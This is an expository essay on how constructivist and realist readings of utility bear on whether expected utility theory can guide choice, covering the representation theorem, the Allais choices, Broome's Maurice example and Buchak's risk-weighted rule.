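# Constructivist and realist readings of utility, and whether expected utility theory can tell an agent what to do

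## What a utility function measures and what it asks of an agent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, that is, of how an agent should choose when it does not know which outcome its choice will bring. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a person. Every possible outcome gets a number, its utility, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

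EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o)

Here P(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes option A, and U(o) is the utility of o. According to the theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest total.

Philosophers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what the numbers U(o) measure, and their answers fall into two broad groups. Constructivists hold that an agent's preferences come first and define its utility function. Realists hold that utility is a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire, and more than a summary of preferences. The distinction affects whether the theory can tell an agent what to do, since an agent can hardly fail to maximize a quantity that theorists define from its existing preferences.

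The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, so "the agent prefers X to Y" is a different claim from "X is better than Y". An outcome is a result that the agent cares about for its own sake. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk decides whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet is an outcome. Leaving the umbrella at home is an act, which matters to the walker only because of its possible outcomes.

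### From satisfaction to preference

Suppose an agent prefers £40 for sure to a ticket with a 50% chance of paying £100 and a 50% chance of paying nothing. The ticket pays £50 on average, so if utility were the same as money, the agent would be making a mistake.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that an agent should average the utility of money rather than the money itself, because the more money people have, the less satisfaction a further sum brings them. He proposed the logarithm of a person's total wealth as the measure of utility. The square root of the prize has a similar shape and is easier to calculate with. If U is the square root of money, the £40 has a utility of √40, or about 6.32, while the ticket has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, so the agent maximizes expected utility by taking the £40. Suppose instead that the agent's desire for money is really linear, so that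 it wants the hundredth pound exactly as much as the first. Then the £40 has a utility of 40 and the ticket has an expected utility of 50, so by taking the £40 the agent has passed up the option that does better by its own desires.

Bernoulli's utility was an amount of satisfaction, and for Jeremy Bentham and the classical utilitarians it was an amount of pleasure or happiness. Preference was derived from utility, since people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that social scientists had no accurate way to measure pleasure and should use only the order in which people rank things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this made preference the basic notion. When theorists returned to numerical utility, they constructed it from preferences.

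### The axioms and the representation theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did most to bring it back, in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities of known prizes, where a prize may itself be a lottery. They laid down conditions on such preferences. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives, there are four:

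- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B somewhere between A and C, then some lottery with only A and C as prizes is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes that lottery worse in its eyes.

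The representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

The proof uses a measuring procedure. In the running example, we set the utility of £0 at 0 and the utility of £100 at 1, then vary the ticket's chance of winning until the agent is indifferent between the ticket and £40. If that happens at a chance of about 63%, the utility of £40 is about 0.63, which matches the square root function (6.32 out of 10). An agent with linear utility would be indifferent at 40%. The preference for £40 over an even chance of £100 shows only that the utility of £40 is above 0.5. The agent's other preferences are needed to single out the square root.

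The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary, because the theorem makes the utility function unique only up to positive linear transformation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant gives a function that represents the agent equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are both good scales of temperature. If U is replaced by 4U + 1, the £40 has a utility of about 26.3 and the ticket has an expected utility of 21, so the £40 still ranks higher. Other transformations can reverse this ranking even when they keep the outcomes in order. For example, squaring the square roots gives back the amounts of money. This function still ranks £100 above £40 and £40 above nothing, but the ticket now ranks higher, by 50 to 40. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore carry information about the agent. Because the zero point and the unit are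 arbitrary, the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's.

The theorem does not show that a rational agent must obey the axioms, though people often draw that conclusion from it. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to have a view on every pair of options, as Completeness requires. Independence is also open to doubt. Suppose that an agent prefers £40 to a ticket with a 50% chance of £100, but also prefers a 5% chance of £100 to a 10% chance of £40. Both preferences look sensible, since a sure thing is worth holding on to, and the bigger prize looks better once both options are long shots. But the long shots are the first two options, each diluted with a 90% chance of nothing, so this pair of preferences violates Independence. No utility function fits both. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires the utility of £40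 to be more than half that of £100, and the second requires it to be less than half. The economist Maurice Allais devised a related pair of choices in the early 1950s. Many people violate Independence in them, and not everyone thinks those people are irrational.

A representation theorem guarantees that an agent's preferences can be described in terms of expected utility, but it does not follow that anything in the agent corresponds to the utility function in that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the step from the description to the agent the Reality Condition and treats it as a separate and controversial premise. Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) shows the problem for the belief side of the theory by pointing out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

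### Constructivism, realism and what lies between

If the agent with its £40 also makes all its other choices among gambles in a way that fits the square root, a constructivist will say that its utility for money is the square root, up to a change of scale. On this view, saying that the agent really wants money linearly adds nothing unless it means that the agent would choose differently somewhere. A realist thinks the suggestion makes sense anyway, because how strongly the agent wants £40 is a fact about it, and its preferences are evidence of that fact that can mislead. For the realist, if the desire is linear, the agent fails to maximize expected utility even though its preferences are orderly throughout.

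*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper mainly about degrees of belief, says that constructivists and realists disagree about the direction of explanation. Constructivists think the pattern of preferences explains why the numbers come out as they do, while realists think the numbers represent a state of the agent that helps to cause the preferences. This is also a fair way to distinguish the two camps on utility, but some people's views fit neither.

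Lara Buchak distinguishes the positions more carefully in *Decision Theory*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*. Buchak separates two disagreements that people tend to conflate when they use the word "realism". The first is whether preferences define an agent's utility function or only allow an observer to discover it. The second is whether utility is psychologically real, like strength of desire, or only a convenient way to represent preferences. Someone who thinks that observers discover utility must also think that it is real, since otherwise there would be nothing to discover. But someone who thinks that preferences define utility can accept or deny that it is real. Formalists say that it is mere notation. Functionalists say that it is a real psychological state, defined partly by its role in producing preferences. Functionalists are therefore constructivists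 on Buchak's first question and realists on the second.

Other writers draw the distinction differently, which makes the literature harder to follow. James Dreier, who supplied the word "constructivism", noted in *Rational Preference* (1996) that "utility" and "preference" have no single agreed meaning, and that the right interpretation depends on what one wants decision theory for. José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009) discusses an "operational" interpretation, on which utility is, in the words of Buchak's review, "simply a measure of preference". Samir Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts a "mentalistic" interpretation, common among philosophers, with a "behaviouristic" one, common among economists. The label "behaviouristic" is a little misleading, because Okasha defines that interpretation by the claim that utilities merely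 represent preferences, and a preference need not be a piece of behaviour. Zynda distinguishes strong from weak realism.

| Term | What it holds about utility | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constructivism | Preferences define it | Constructivism (Dreier, Buchak) |
| Formalism | Preferences define it, and it is only notation | Operational (Bermúdez), behaviouristic (Okasha) |
| Functionalism | It is psychologically real, and its role in producing preferences partly constitutes it | A constructivist form of psychological realism (Buchak) |
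| Realism | It is psychologically real | Psychological realism (Buchak), weak realism (Zynda), mentalistic (Okasha) |
| Strong realism | It is real and exists independently of preferences | Non-constructivist realism (Buchak), strong realism (Zynda) |

### Two demands under one slogan

"Maximize expected utility" has two readings, and the difference matters for all of these positions. On the first, the agent already has a utility function and must maximize its expectation. Philosophers call this the maximization norm and describe it as narrow in scope, because it takes the utility function as given and constrains only what the agent does with it. On the second, wide-scope reading, there must be some utility function whose expectation the agent maximizes. By the representation theorem, an agent meets this demand exactly when its preferences satisfy the axioms, so it is the same as the demand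 to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, called the axiom norm.

The maximization norm is stricter than the axioms. An agent that always maximizes the expectation of its own utility function obeys the axioms automatically, because that function then represents its preferences. But an agent can obey the axioms without following the norm. The agent whose desire for money is linear but whose choices all follow the square root satisfies every axiom, yet it breaks the maximization norm every time it takes £40 over the ticket. As Buchak notes, a strong realist who wants to derive the maximization norm from the axioms will need a further principle linking the function the theorem produces to the one the agent actually has.

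The norms also differ in how much they help an agent whose preferences violate the axioms. The agent from earlier prefers £40 to the ticket, and a 5% chance of £100 to a 10% chance of £40. The axiom norm requires it to change at least one of these preferences. It could reverse its preference about the sure £40, so that linear utility would fit, or its preference between the long shots, so that the square root would fit. The axiom norm doesn't favour either change. The maximization norm does, provided there is a fact about how much the agent wants the money. If its desire is linear, it should have taken the ticket.

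A formalist cannot make that proviso, because if there is no such thing as utility, the only sensible demand is the axiom norm. Strong realists can accept both norms, and Buchak argues that in many cases functionalists can too. For example, an agent might choose for years as linear utility would have it, then take the £40 once when tired. The settled pattern is enough to give the agent a linear utility function, so the single choice can count as a lapse from its own function. How far functionalists can use this reasoning depends on how much of the pattern survives.

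The maximization norm came first historically. When Blaise Pascal and Bernoulli recommended maximizing an expectation, they took the quantity to be maximized, money or satisfaction, as given. A central argument for maximizing was that it gives better results in the long run. Someone offered our choice a thousand times would collect £40,000 by always taking the sure sum and about £50,000 by always taking the ticket. That argument has lost favour, partly because people make many of their most important decisions only once. Wide-scope, constructivist views are now the most popular, and their defenders argue for the axioms instead.

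## The constructivist reading, on which preferences define utility

Constructivism appeals most to philosophers who follow David Hume in thinking that reason cannot tell people what to want. In Hume's best-known example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger makes no mistake of reasoning. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) divides Hume's followers into two groups. Extreme Humeans think that people can rationally have any preferences at all. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but think that some combinations are, such as those that violate Transitivity. The label "Humean" is loose, because Hume himself denied that actions can be rational at all, as Sugden points out in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* (2006).

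Expected utility theory looks like what a moderate Humean needs, since its axioms restrict only how preferences combine. James Dreier has this use in mind in *Rational preference*, where he asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of what it is rational to do. He admits he hopes the project works, because he finds the Humean view so attractive.

Humeans can't define utility as pleasure, as Bentham did, because the theory would then require everyone to pursue their own pleasure. Johanna Thoma notes in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that people who gave up some of their own happiness for somebody else's would always be irrational. Humeans reject this because they hold that reason doesn't determine people's ends. Defining utility by preferences avoids the problem, since the altruist's utility function gives a high number to the other person's happiness, and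 the miser's gives a high number to money.

This argument doesn't quite establish constructivism, since a realist can also avoid the problem by saying that utility is strength of desire, whatever the desire is for. But constructivism also makes utilities easier to discover. Buchak observes that it is not clear people can find out their precise utilities by looking inward. They can usually say which of two options they prefer, though, and the representation theorem turns enough of those answers into numbers.

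Constructivists still have to explain why anyone should obey the axioms, and they often compare them to logic. Logic shows which beliefs are consistent with one another, whatever the beliefs are about, and the axioms are supposed to do the same for preferences. There are also arguments that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that an agent who violates one of them will sometimes turn down free information. J. David Velleman, another defender of constructivism, argued that agents have a reason to satisfy the axioms because doing so makes them easier to understand, both for other people and for themselves.

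### Whether anyone can disobey

Critics object that on this reading "maximize expected utility" is empty advice. Thoma presents this as a dilemma. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, it already prefers whatever has the highest expected utility, so it only has to act on its preferences. If its preferences violate the axioms, it has no utility function, so it has nothing to maximize.

Constructivists can concede all of this, because the demand they want to defend is the axiom norm, and people do break that. The clearest evidence is the pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised. In each choice, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize:

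| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe lottery in the first choice, which makes them millionaires for certain, and the risky one in the second, where they will probably win nothing either way. No utility function fits both preferences. To see this, set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $5 million at 1, and let u be the utility of $1 million. The first preference requires that

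u > 0.89u + 0.10, so u > 10/11

and the second requires that

0.10 > 0.11u, so u < 10/11.

The axiom norm therefore has some content, since it forbids a pair of preferences that many sensible people have.

Leonard Savage, who extended the representation theorem to cases where the agent supplies its own probabilities, thought it was right to forbid the Allais preferences, and so does Broome. Within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever lottery the agent takes, so on their view those tickets can't give it a reason to prefer either one. Once we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. Thoma replies that this assumes each ticket gives the agent reasons independently of the others. Someone who wants a guarantee of being rich cares about a feature of all 100 tickets together. Buchak also denies that taking the means to one's ends requires Independence, and has defended a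 theory that permits the Allais preferences.

Constructivists are in a weaker position than realists to criticize the Allais preferences. A realist can at least try to argue that people with these preferences will get less of what they want on average, but on the constructivist view these people have no utility function, so there is no quantity for them to get less of. Constructivists therefore have to rely entirely on the axioms and the arguments for them.

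### Redescribing the outcomes

How much the axioms rule out also depends on what counts as a preference and what counts as an outcome. Many economists identify preference with choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes Completeness automatically true, provided that the agent must choose something. Adrian Piper goes further in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, arguing that if an action counts as maximizing utility just because the agent performed it, then any ranking the agent makes at a given moment will pass as consistent.

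To find an inconsistency, then, an observer has to compare several choices and show that the same outcomes appear in them. But the agent can always deny that the outcomes were the same. Someone with the Allais preferences could say that winning nothing in the first choice is worse than winning nothing in the second, because in the first they gave up a sure million. Suppose that $1 million has a utility of 0.9, that an ordinary $0 still has a utility of 0, and that "$0 after giving up a sure million" has a utility of −0.2. Then the safe lottery in the first choice is worth 0.9, and the risky one is worth

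0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.899.

In the second choice, the risky lottery is worth 0.10 and the safe one 0.099. Both of the agent's preferences now maximize expected utility.

Some redescriptions of this kind are reasonable. Thoma gives an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which the agent has a 99% chance of a trip to Venice and must choose a consolation prize in case it loses. It would normally rather watch a film about Venice than be bored at home, but it chooses boredom because the film would remind it of what it had missed. This violates Independence if "watching the film" counts as the same outcome whether or not the agent has just lost the trip, but nobody thinks the agent is confused, because watching the film after narrowly losing the trip is a different experience.

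The Allais choices are harder to judge. Michael Weber argued in 1998 that disappointment and regret cannot explain them away. Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *Localism in decision theory* (2017). He thinks the choices are a problem only for theorists who refuse to let outcomes include facts about risk. If someone dislikes risk for its own sake, he thinks the description of what they get should include the risk.

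The trouble is that redescription has no natural stopping point. Buchak explains why with an example of Broome's. A traveller named Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. These preferences go round in a circle, so they violate Transitivity. Maurice can escape the charge by splitting "home" into two outcomes: staying at home after turning down Rome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains. He then ranks the four outcomes like this:

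home (having refused Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having refused the mountains).

Described this way, Maurice's preferences are no longer circular, and the description looks like an accurate account of what he cares about. But anyone with circular preferences could redescribe their outcomes this way, even someone who was simply muddled. If every outcome includes the option the agent turned down, no outcome ever appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict.

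Maurice's preferences can now conflict with the axioms only over pairs of outcomes he could never choose between, such as the two ways of staying at home. Completeness requires him to rank these pairs too, and Broome calls such preferences non-practical. If we describe each of the three holidays by which of the other two Maurice turned down, there are six outcomes and fifteen pairs, but he could only ever choose between the members of three pairs. If theorists can fill in the other twelve however they like, they can make any set of choices satisfy the axioms. Most philosophers therefore accept that some rule must determine when two outcomes count as different.

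### Three rules for Maurice

Broome's own rule treats two outcomes as distinct exactly when they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. Maurice is therefore consistent if and only if it is rational to mind having refused the mountains. The rule lets the axioms constrain preferences substantially, but a Humean can't use it, because it relies on a standard of what is worth caring about that doesn't come from Maurice. Broome argues against Humeans that without such a rule they must allow any pattern of choices, so the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

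Dreier tries to save the moderate position with a rule that appeals only to the agent, on which two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) quotes Dreier's suggestion that we ask Maurice whether he chooses the mountains because of how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home. He is consistent if he does, but irrational if he never noticed the circle or noticed it and didn't care. Two people could therefore make exactly the same choices even though only one of them is irrational.

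Mamou objects that Dreier tests the wrong preference. Mamou imagines a traveller called Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice for a different reason: she gets homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Asking her how she feels about refusing the mountains would reveal nothing. This is a good objection to the question that Dreier puts to Maurice, but it doesn't refute the general rule, because Mauricette does have a preference between Rome with home as the alternative and Rome without it. Mamou's more serious objection is that, if the rule is to cover every case, agents may have to examine a great many preferences about choices they could never face before they can know whether they are rational.

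The rule also creates a problem for constructivists who identify preference with choice. An observer can't infer a preference between two options from Maurice's choices if the options are never available together, and so has to find out what he thinks in some other way. Dreier's rule therefore suits constructivists who treat preferences as states of mind, such as the judgement that one option is better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers understand preferences this way.

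Philip Pettit counts two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or dislikes. Maurice is consistent if staying at home after refusing the mountains has a property that he dislikes, such as cowardice. This rule also doesn't restrict his ends, so a Humean can accept it. But it is awkward for a constructivist, because Pettit doesn't think we can define caring about a property in terms of preferences between outcomes. We would then need to know something about Maurice's desires before we could work out his utilities from his preferences, and a constructivist who accepts this has given up the claim that preferences come first.

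Dreier's rule therefore seems the best of the three for a Humean constructivist, but it doesn't restore all the prohibitions that the axioms seemed to impose. It allows any pattern of choices as long as the agent has the preferences that would justify it. The Allais preferences, for example, are consistent if the agent really does find winning nothing worse after giving up a sure million than she otherwise would, and the difference is large enough that her choices maximize expected utility.

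Schwarz thinks Humeans should be happy with this. If people have a basic desire to choose one way in one situation and another way in the next, then they should do so by their own standards. The theory still restricts which preferences people can have together, and which choices fit their beliefs and desires. Only the first restriction helps a strict constructivist, who thinks there are no strengths of desire apart from preferences.

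Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently, by arguing that decision theory was never supposed to settle how to describe a choice. It starts with a description that includes everything the agent cares about, and tests whether the agent's preferences are consistent under that description. Maurice can't claim that both the three-outcome and the four-outcome descriptions are complete. This is a fair account of how decision theorists work, but someone still has to say which description is correct, and Mamou accepts that Broome's worry could return at that step.

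### Whether the theory can guide a choice

Even if the axioms do forbid something, they may not help someone who is trying to decide. In one of Thoma's examples, a person is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. A year on a sound boat has a utility of 200, a year on a leaky one has a utility of 20, and staying at home has a utility of 100. Going has an expected utility of 110, so the person should go.

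A realist who thinks people can tell how strongly they want things can use this method to reach a decision. For a constructivist, the numbers summarize preferences the person already has, though they can still be useful. If the person is indifferent between staying at home and a 44% chance of the good voyage (with the leaky boat otherwise), consistency requires them to accept a 50% chance. But someone who has never thought about life at sea may have no such preferences, and then there are no numbers to use.

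José Luis Bermúdez bases a much broader attack on this sort of difficulty in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which Buchak reviewed when it appeared in 2009. He distinguishes three jobs that people want decision theory to do: guide agents who are deliberating, let others assess whether an agent chose rationally, and explain and predict what agents do. Assessment covers how the agent set up the problem as well as the final choice, since an agent can go wrong by, for example, overlooking an option.

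Bermúdez first combines the operational interpretation of utility with the claim that choice reveals preference. This gives agents a little guidance, which is to make their preferences consistent. Bermúdez argues that it can't be used to assess them, because it places no restriction on what they do in new situations. If our would-be sailor has never had to choose between anything like these options, either decision will reveal a new preference, and a utility function can be found to fit it. The interpretation also can't explain choices, because if preferring the boat is just choosing it, the preference can't have caused the choice.

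One remedy is to say that a choice reveals a preference, which philosophers call a considered preference, only when it agrees with what the agent says. Bermúdez replies that this leads to a regress. Suppose someone says they prefer to stay at home but keeps looking at boats and finally buys one. They have to decide whether to endorse the statement or the purchase. To decide that rationally, they need a considered preference about which to endorse, and their words and behaviour may conflict about that too. The regress is a problem for anyone who defines preference by agreement between speech and action. It seems less of a problem for constructivists who think of preferences as judgements, since they can treat the purchase as a lapse. But they still can't say what the person should judge about an option that is completely new to them.

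Bermúdez also considers dropping preference and letting utility measure how good outcomes really are. We could then assess new choices as right or wrong. But agents couldn't use the theory to deliberate, because they have only their own beliefs about what is good, which may be wrong. For the same reason, facts about goodness don't explain what agents do. If we replace real goodness with what the agent thinks is good, the problems of the operational interpretation return.

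The same conflict appears when Bermúdez discusses how to describe outcomes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, most people preferred the gamble to 400 certain deaths. A theorist who wants to assess these people will probably treat the two descriptions as equivalent and call the preferences inconsistent, but one who wants to explain their choices has to treat the descriptions as different, because they had different effects. Bermúdez thinks Broome's rule doesn't help, because we would already need a theory of rational preference to apply it.

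Choices made over time raise a similar problem. Suppose someone wants to go to a bar without drinking, but knows that once there they will want to drink. A resolute chooser goes to the bar and sticks to the plan. Sticking to the plan makes sense to an observer who looks at the person's life as a whole, but this gives the person at the bar no guidance. If they now prefer to keep to the plan, they are just following their present preferences, and if they don't, it is hard to see what could move them to keep to it. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez describes this as a clash between perspectives.

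Bermúdez concludes that no version of decision theory can do even two of the three jobs, then argues that no version can do any of them, because failing at one means failing at the others. He argues that we should bring our preferences into line with the axioms only because we deliberate with those preferences, so a theory that can't guide deliberation has no authority to assess it. And he argues that we trust the theory as a guide because it makes our ordinary ideas of belief and desire precise, which would also make it good at explaining behaviour.

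Buchak finds the first conclusion mostly convincing but not the second, because the arguments for them conflict. Most of the book relies on an observer being able to use information the agent lacks, such as what is really good or how the agent should have set up the problem. If assessment can draw on such information, its authority can't come entirely from the agent's deliberation. Buchak therefore thinks it more plausible that a theory can assess choices without being able to guide them. Thoma gives a reason to agree. If most people are bad at calculating expected utility, they might choose better by using rules of thumb, and expected utility could still be the right standard for judging the results.

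Buchak also mentions another way out, which is to assess agents only on what they do with the information they have. Someone who overlooks an option would then be making some other kind of mistake, not an irrational choice. This weaker standard suits a Humean constructivist. On a Humean view, a person's first preference about life at sea is not something reason could get wrong, so the theory is not defective for leaving that preference open. The theory will still disappoint someone who hoped to use the utilities to decide whether to buy the boat.

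## The realist reading, on which utility is more than a summary of preferences

On the realist reading, there may already be a fact about how much someone wants to spend a year at sea, even if they have never faced a choice like it. If utility exists before the choice, it can explain why people choose as they do, and people can fail to maximize it.

The agent with the square-root utility function preferred £40 to an even chance of £100. A realist can explain this preference by saying that the agent wants each further pound less than the one before. A formalist can't explain it this way, because the formalist's utility function is a summary of the agent's preferences, including this one.

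Realists can also make sense of ordinary mistakes. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but won't do so to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Both trips save $10, so it is hard to see how both choices could maximize expected utility. A theorist could say that these shoppers get extra pleasure from a large percentage discount. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every impulse, bias and habit, it is just what remains of preference once we take out belief, and it becomes trivial to say that people ought to maximize it. If utility is instead strength of desire, the shoppers may be getting less of what they want than they could.

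### Whether science needs real utilities

Many economists prefer to leave mental states out of their theories. In a 2008 paper defending "mindless economics", Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) answer that other sciences don't work this way. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists see only the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. Dietrich and List call their view mentalism. They give preferences and beliefs the same standing as electrons, and hold that we should accept preferences and beliefs as real if our best theory of behaviour needs them.

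They add that a science's evidence tends to grow. Economists could use what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains, as well as what they choose. In the £40 case, such evidence might show whether an agent's desire for money is linear even when all its choices fit a square-root utility function.

The comparison with electrons supports realism about desires in general better than realism about the utilities in expected utility theory. Physicists believe in electrons because the theories that include them succeed. Expected utility theory has done less well as a theory of how people choose, and Meacham and Weisberg cite several rivals that predict choices better, including Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory.

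Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, raises a different objection. She accepts that good explanations of choice often cite mental states, but denies that the preferences and utilities of decision theory are the right ones to cite. If someone asks why I drank from the mug, I can say that I wanted some coffee. Decision theory needs a much more detailed preference, such as one for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when I am not running late, with enough left for my flatmate. The example of Maurice's holidays showed why the theory needs such detail, but Thoma thinks it implausible that people have a separate attitude to every such outcome, especially when they choose out of habit.

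She therefore recommends treating the theory's preferences as descriptions of choice, and using patterns in them to work out what people want. If I take the last of the coffee when I live alone but leave it when I have a flatmate, the pattern suggests that I care about the flatmate. The approach also works for rats and pigeons, whose choices economists have modelled in the same way without assuming that they think as people do.

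Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, agrees that ignoring the psychology has benefits but complains that Thoma doesn't weigh the drawbacks. Thoma herself allows that the psychology may be worth examining when people systematically violate the theory, as they do in choices like Allais's. Her argument also leaves realists free to believe that desires for coffee or for a flatmate's goodwill have strengths, but they would still have to say how such general desires combine into one number for each detailed outcome.

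### The same preferences from different minds

Realists face a harder problem when they try to derive the maximization norm from the axioms, because the utility function that the representation theorem supplies may not be the agent's own.

Zynda's example shows how large the gap is. He multiplies an agent's probabilities by 9 and adds 1, so that its degrees of belief run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. An even chance becomes 5.5. These numbers break the laws of probability, since heads and tails now add up to 11 while certainty is 10. But they fit the same preferences if we also change the rule for combining them with utilities. The new rule, set out in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, multiplies each outcome's utility by the new degree of belief, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. With square-root utility, the ticket scores 5.5 × 10 −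 10 = 45 and the sure £40 scores 10 × 6.32 − 6.32, or about 57. Each score is nine times the option's expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices.

We can do the same with utility:

| Utility of money | Rule | Sure £40 | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the prize | Maximize expected utility | √40 ≈ 6.32 | ½ × √100 = 5 |
| Equal to the prize | Maximize the expected square root of utility | √40 ≈ 6.32 | ½ × √100 = 5 |

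The two rows agree about every gamble. The theorem singles out the square root (up to a change of scale) only if we assume that the agent maximizes an expectation, which is what the realist was trying to prove.

Zynda responded by treating as real only what all such representations share. An agent can then think that A is more likely than B, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People would quickly choose whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would need longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being the alien, presumably because their degrees of belief in those two claims are close. The same response would be even less attractive for utility, because it would leave only the order of the outcomes, which doesn't settle whether to take the ticket.

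Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a thing as something it isn't. For example, we could represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now greatly desires to put Irene Adler in danger, but he still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. The representation theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, because it considers only his preferences. In another example, drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. Jones still satisfies the axioms as long as some puritan who maximizes expected utility would have all the same preferences.

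To rule out such cases, the realist needs the further premise that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the function in the theorem describes the agent's actual utilities. Meacham and Weisberg consider two readings of this premise. If it is a claim about psychology, we have no evidence for it, since human preferences don't satisfy the axioms and nobody has studied agents whose preferences do. If it is a definition of "utility", it is true, but then every agent with a utility function automatically maximizes expected utility, which is the same emptiness that critics object to in constructivism.

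A realist could settle for the weaker conclusion that people should act *as if* they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only tells people to satisfy the axioms, which the argument assumed at the start, so the theorem adds nothing. They would rather defend expected utility as philosophers defend ethical principles, by considering its advantages and disadvantages and how well it fits our judgements about cases. Realists can argue this way, but they must then defend averaging against other rules.

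### A rival to the expectation rule

One such rule comes from Buchak, who thinks that preferences depend on three things: how much an agent values each outcome, how likely it thinks each outcome is, and how much weight it gives to what happens if things go badly. For a gamble with two outcomes, its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = U(worse) + r(p) × [U(better) − U(worse)].

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case.

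Suppose this agent's desire for money is linear. The ticket is worth 0 + 0.25 × (100 − 0) = 25, and the sure £40 is worth 40, so the agent takes the £40. This choice is right by Buchak's rule but a mistake by the maximization norm, since the ticket has an expected utility of 50.

The usual way of measuring utility would not distinguish this agent from the one with square-root utility. When we vary the ticket's chance of winning, this agent is indifferent between the ticket and £40 when p² × 100 = 40, or at a chance of about 63%, as we found for the square-root agent. The two agents agree whenever each gamble has a single prize and otherwise pays nothing, but they disagree about some other gambles. If the choice is between £60 and an even chance of £100 or £36, the square-root agent takes the gamble, because ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 is more than √60, or about 7.7. The risk-weighting agent takes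 the £60, because it values the gamble at 36 + 0.25 × 64 = 52.

Buchak's rule also permits the Allais preferences without any redescription of the outcomes. Set the utility of $0 at 0, of $1 million at 0.5 and of $5 million at 1, and keep r(p) = p². With three possible prizes, we start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, weighted by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. In the first choice the safe lottery is worth 0.5, and the risky one is worth

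0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 ≈ 0.495.

In the second choice, the risky lottery is worth 0.10² × 1 = 0.01, and the safe one is worth 0.11² × 0.5, or about 0.006. So the agent takes the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second, as many people do.

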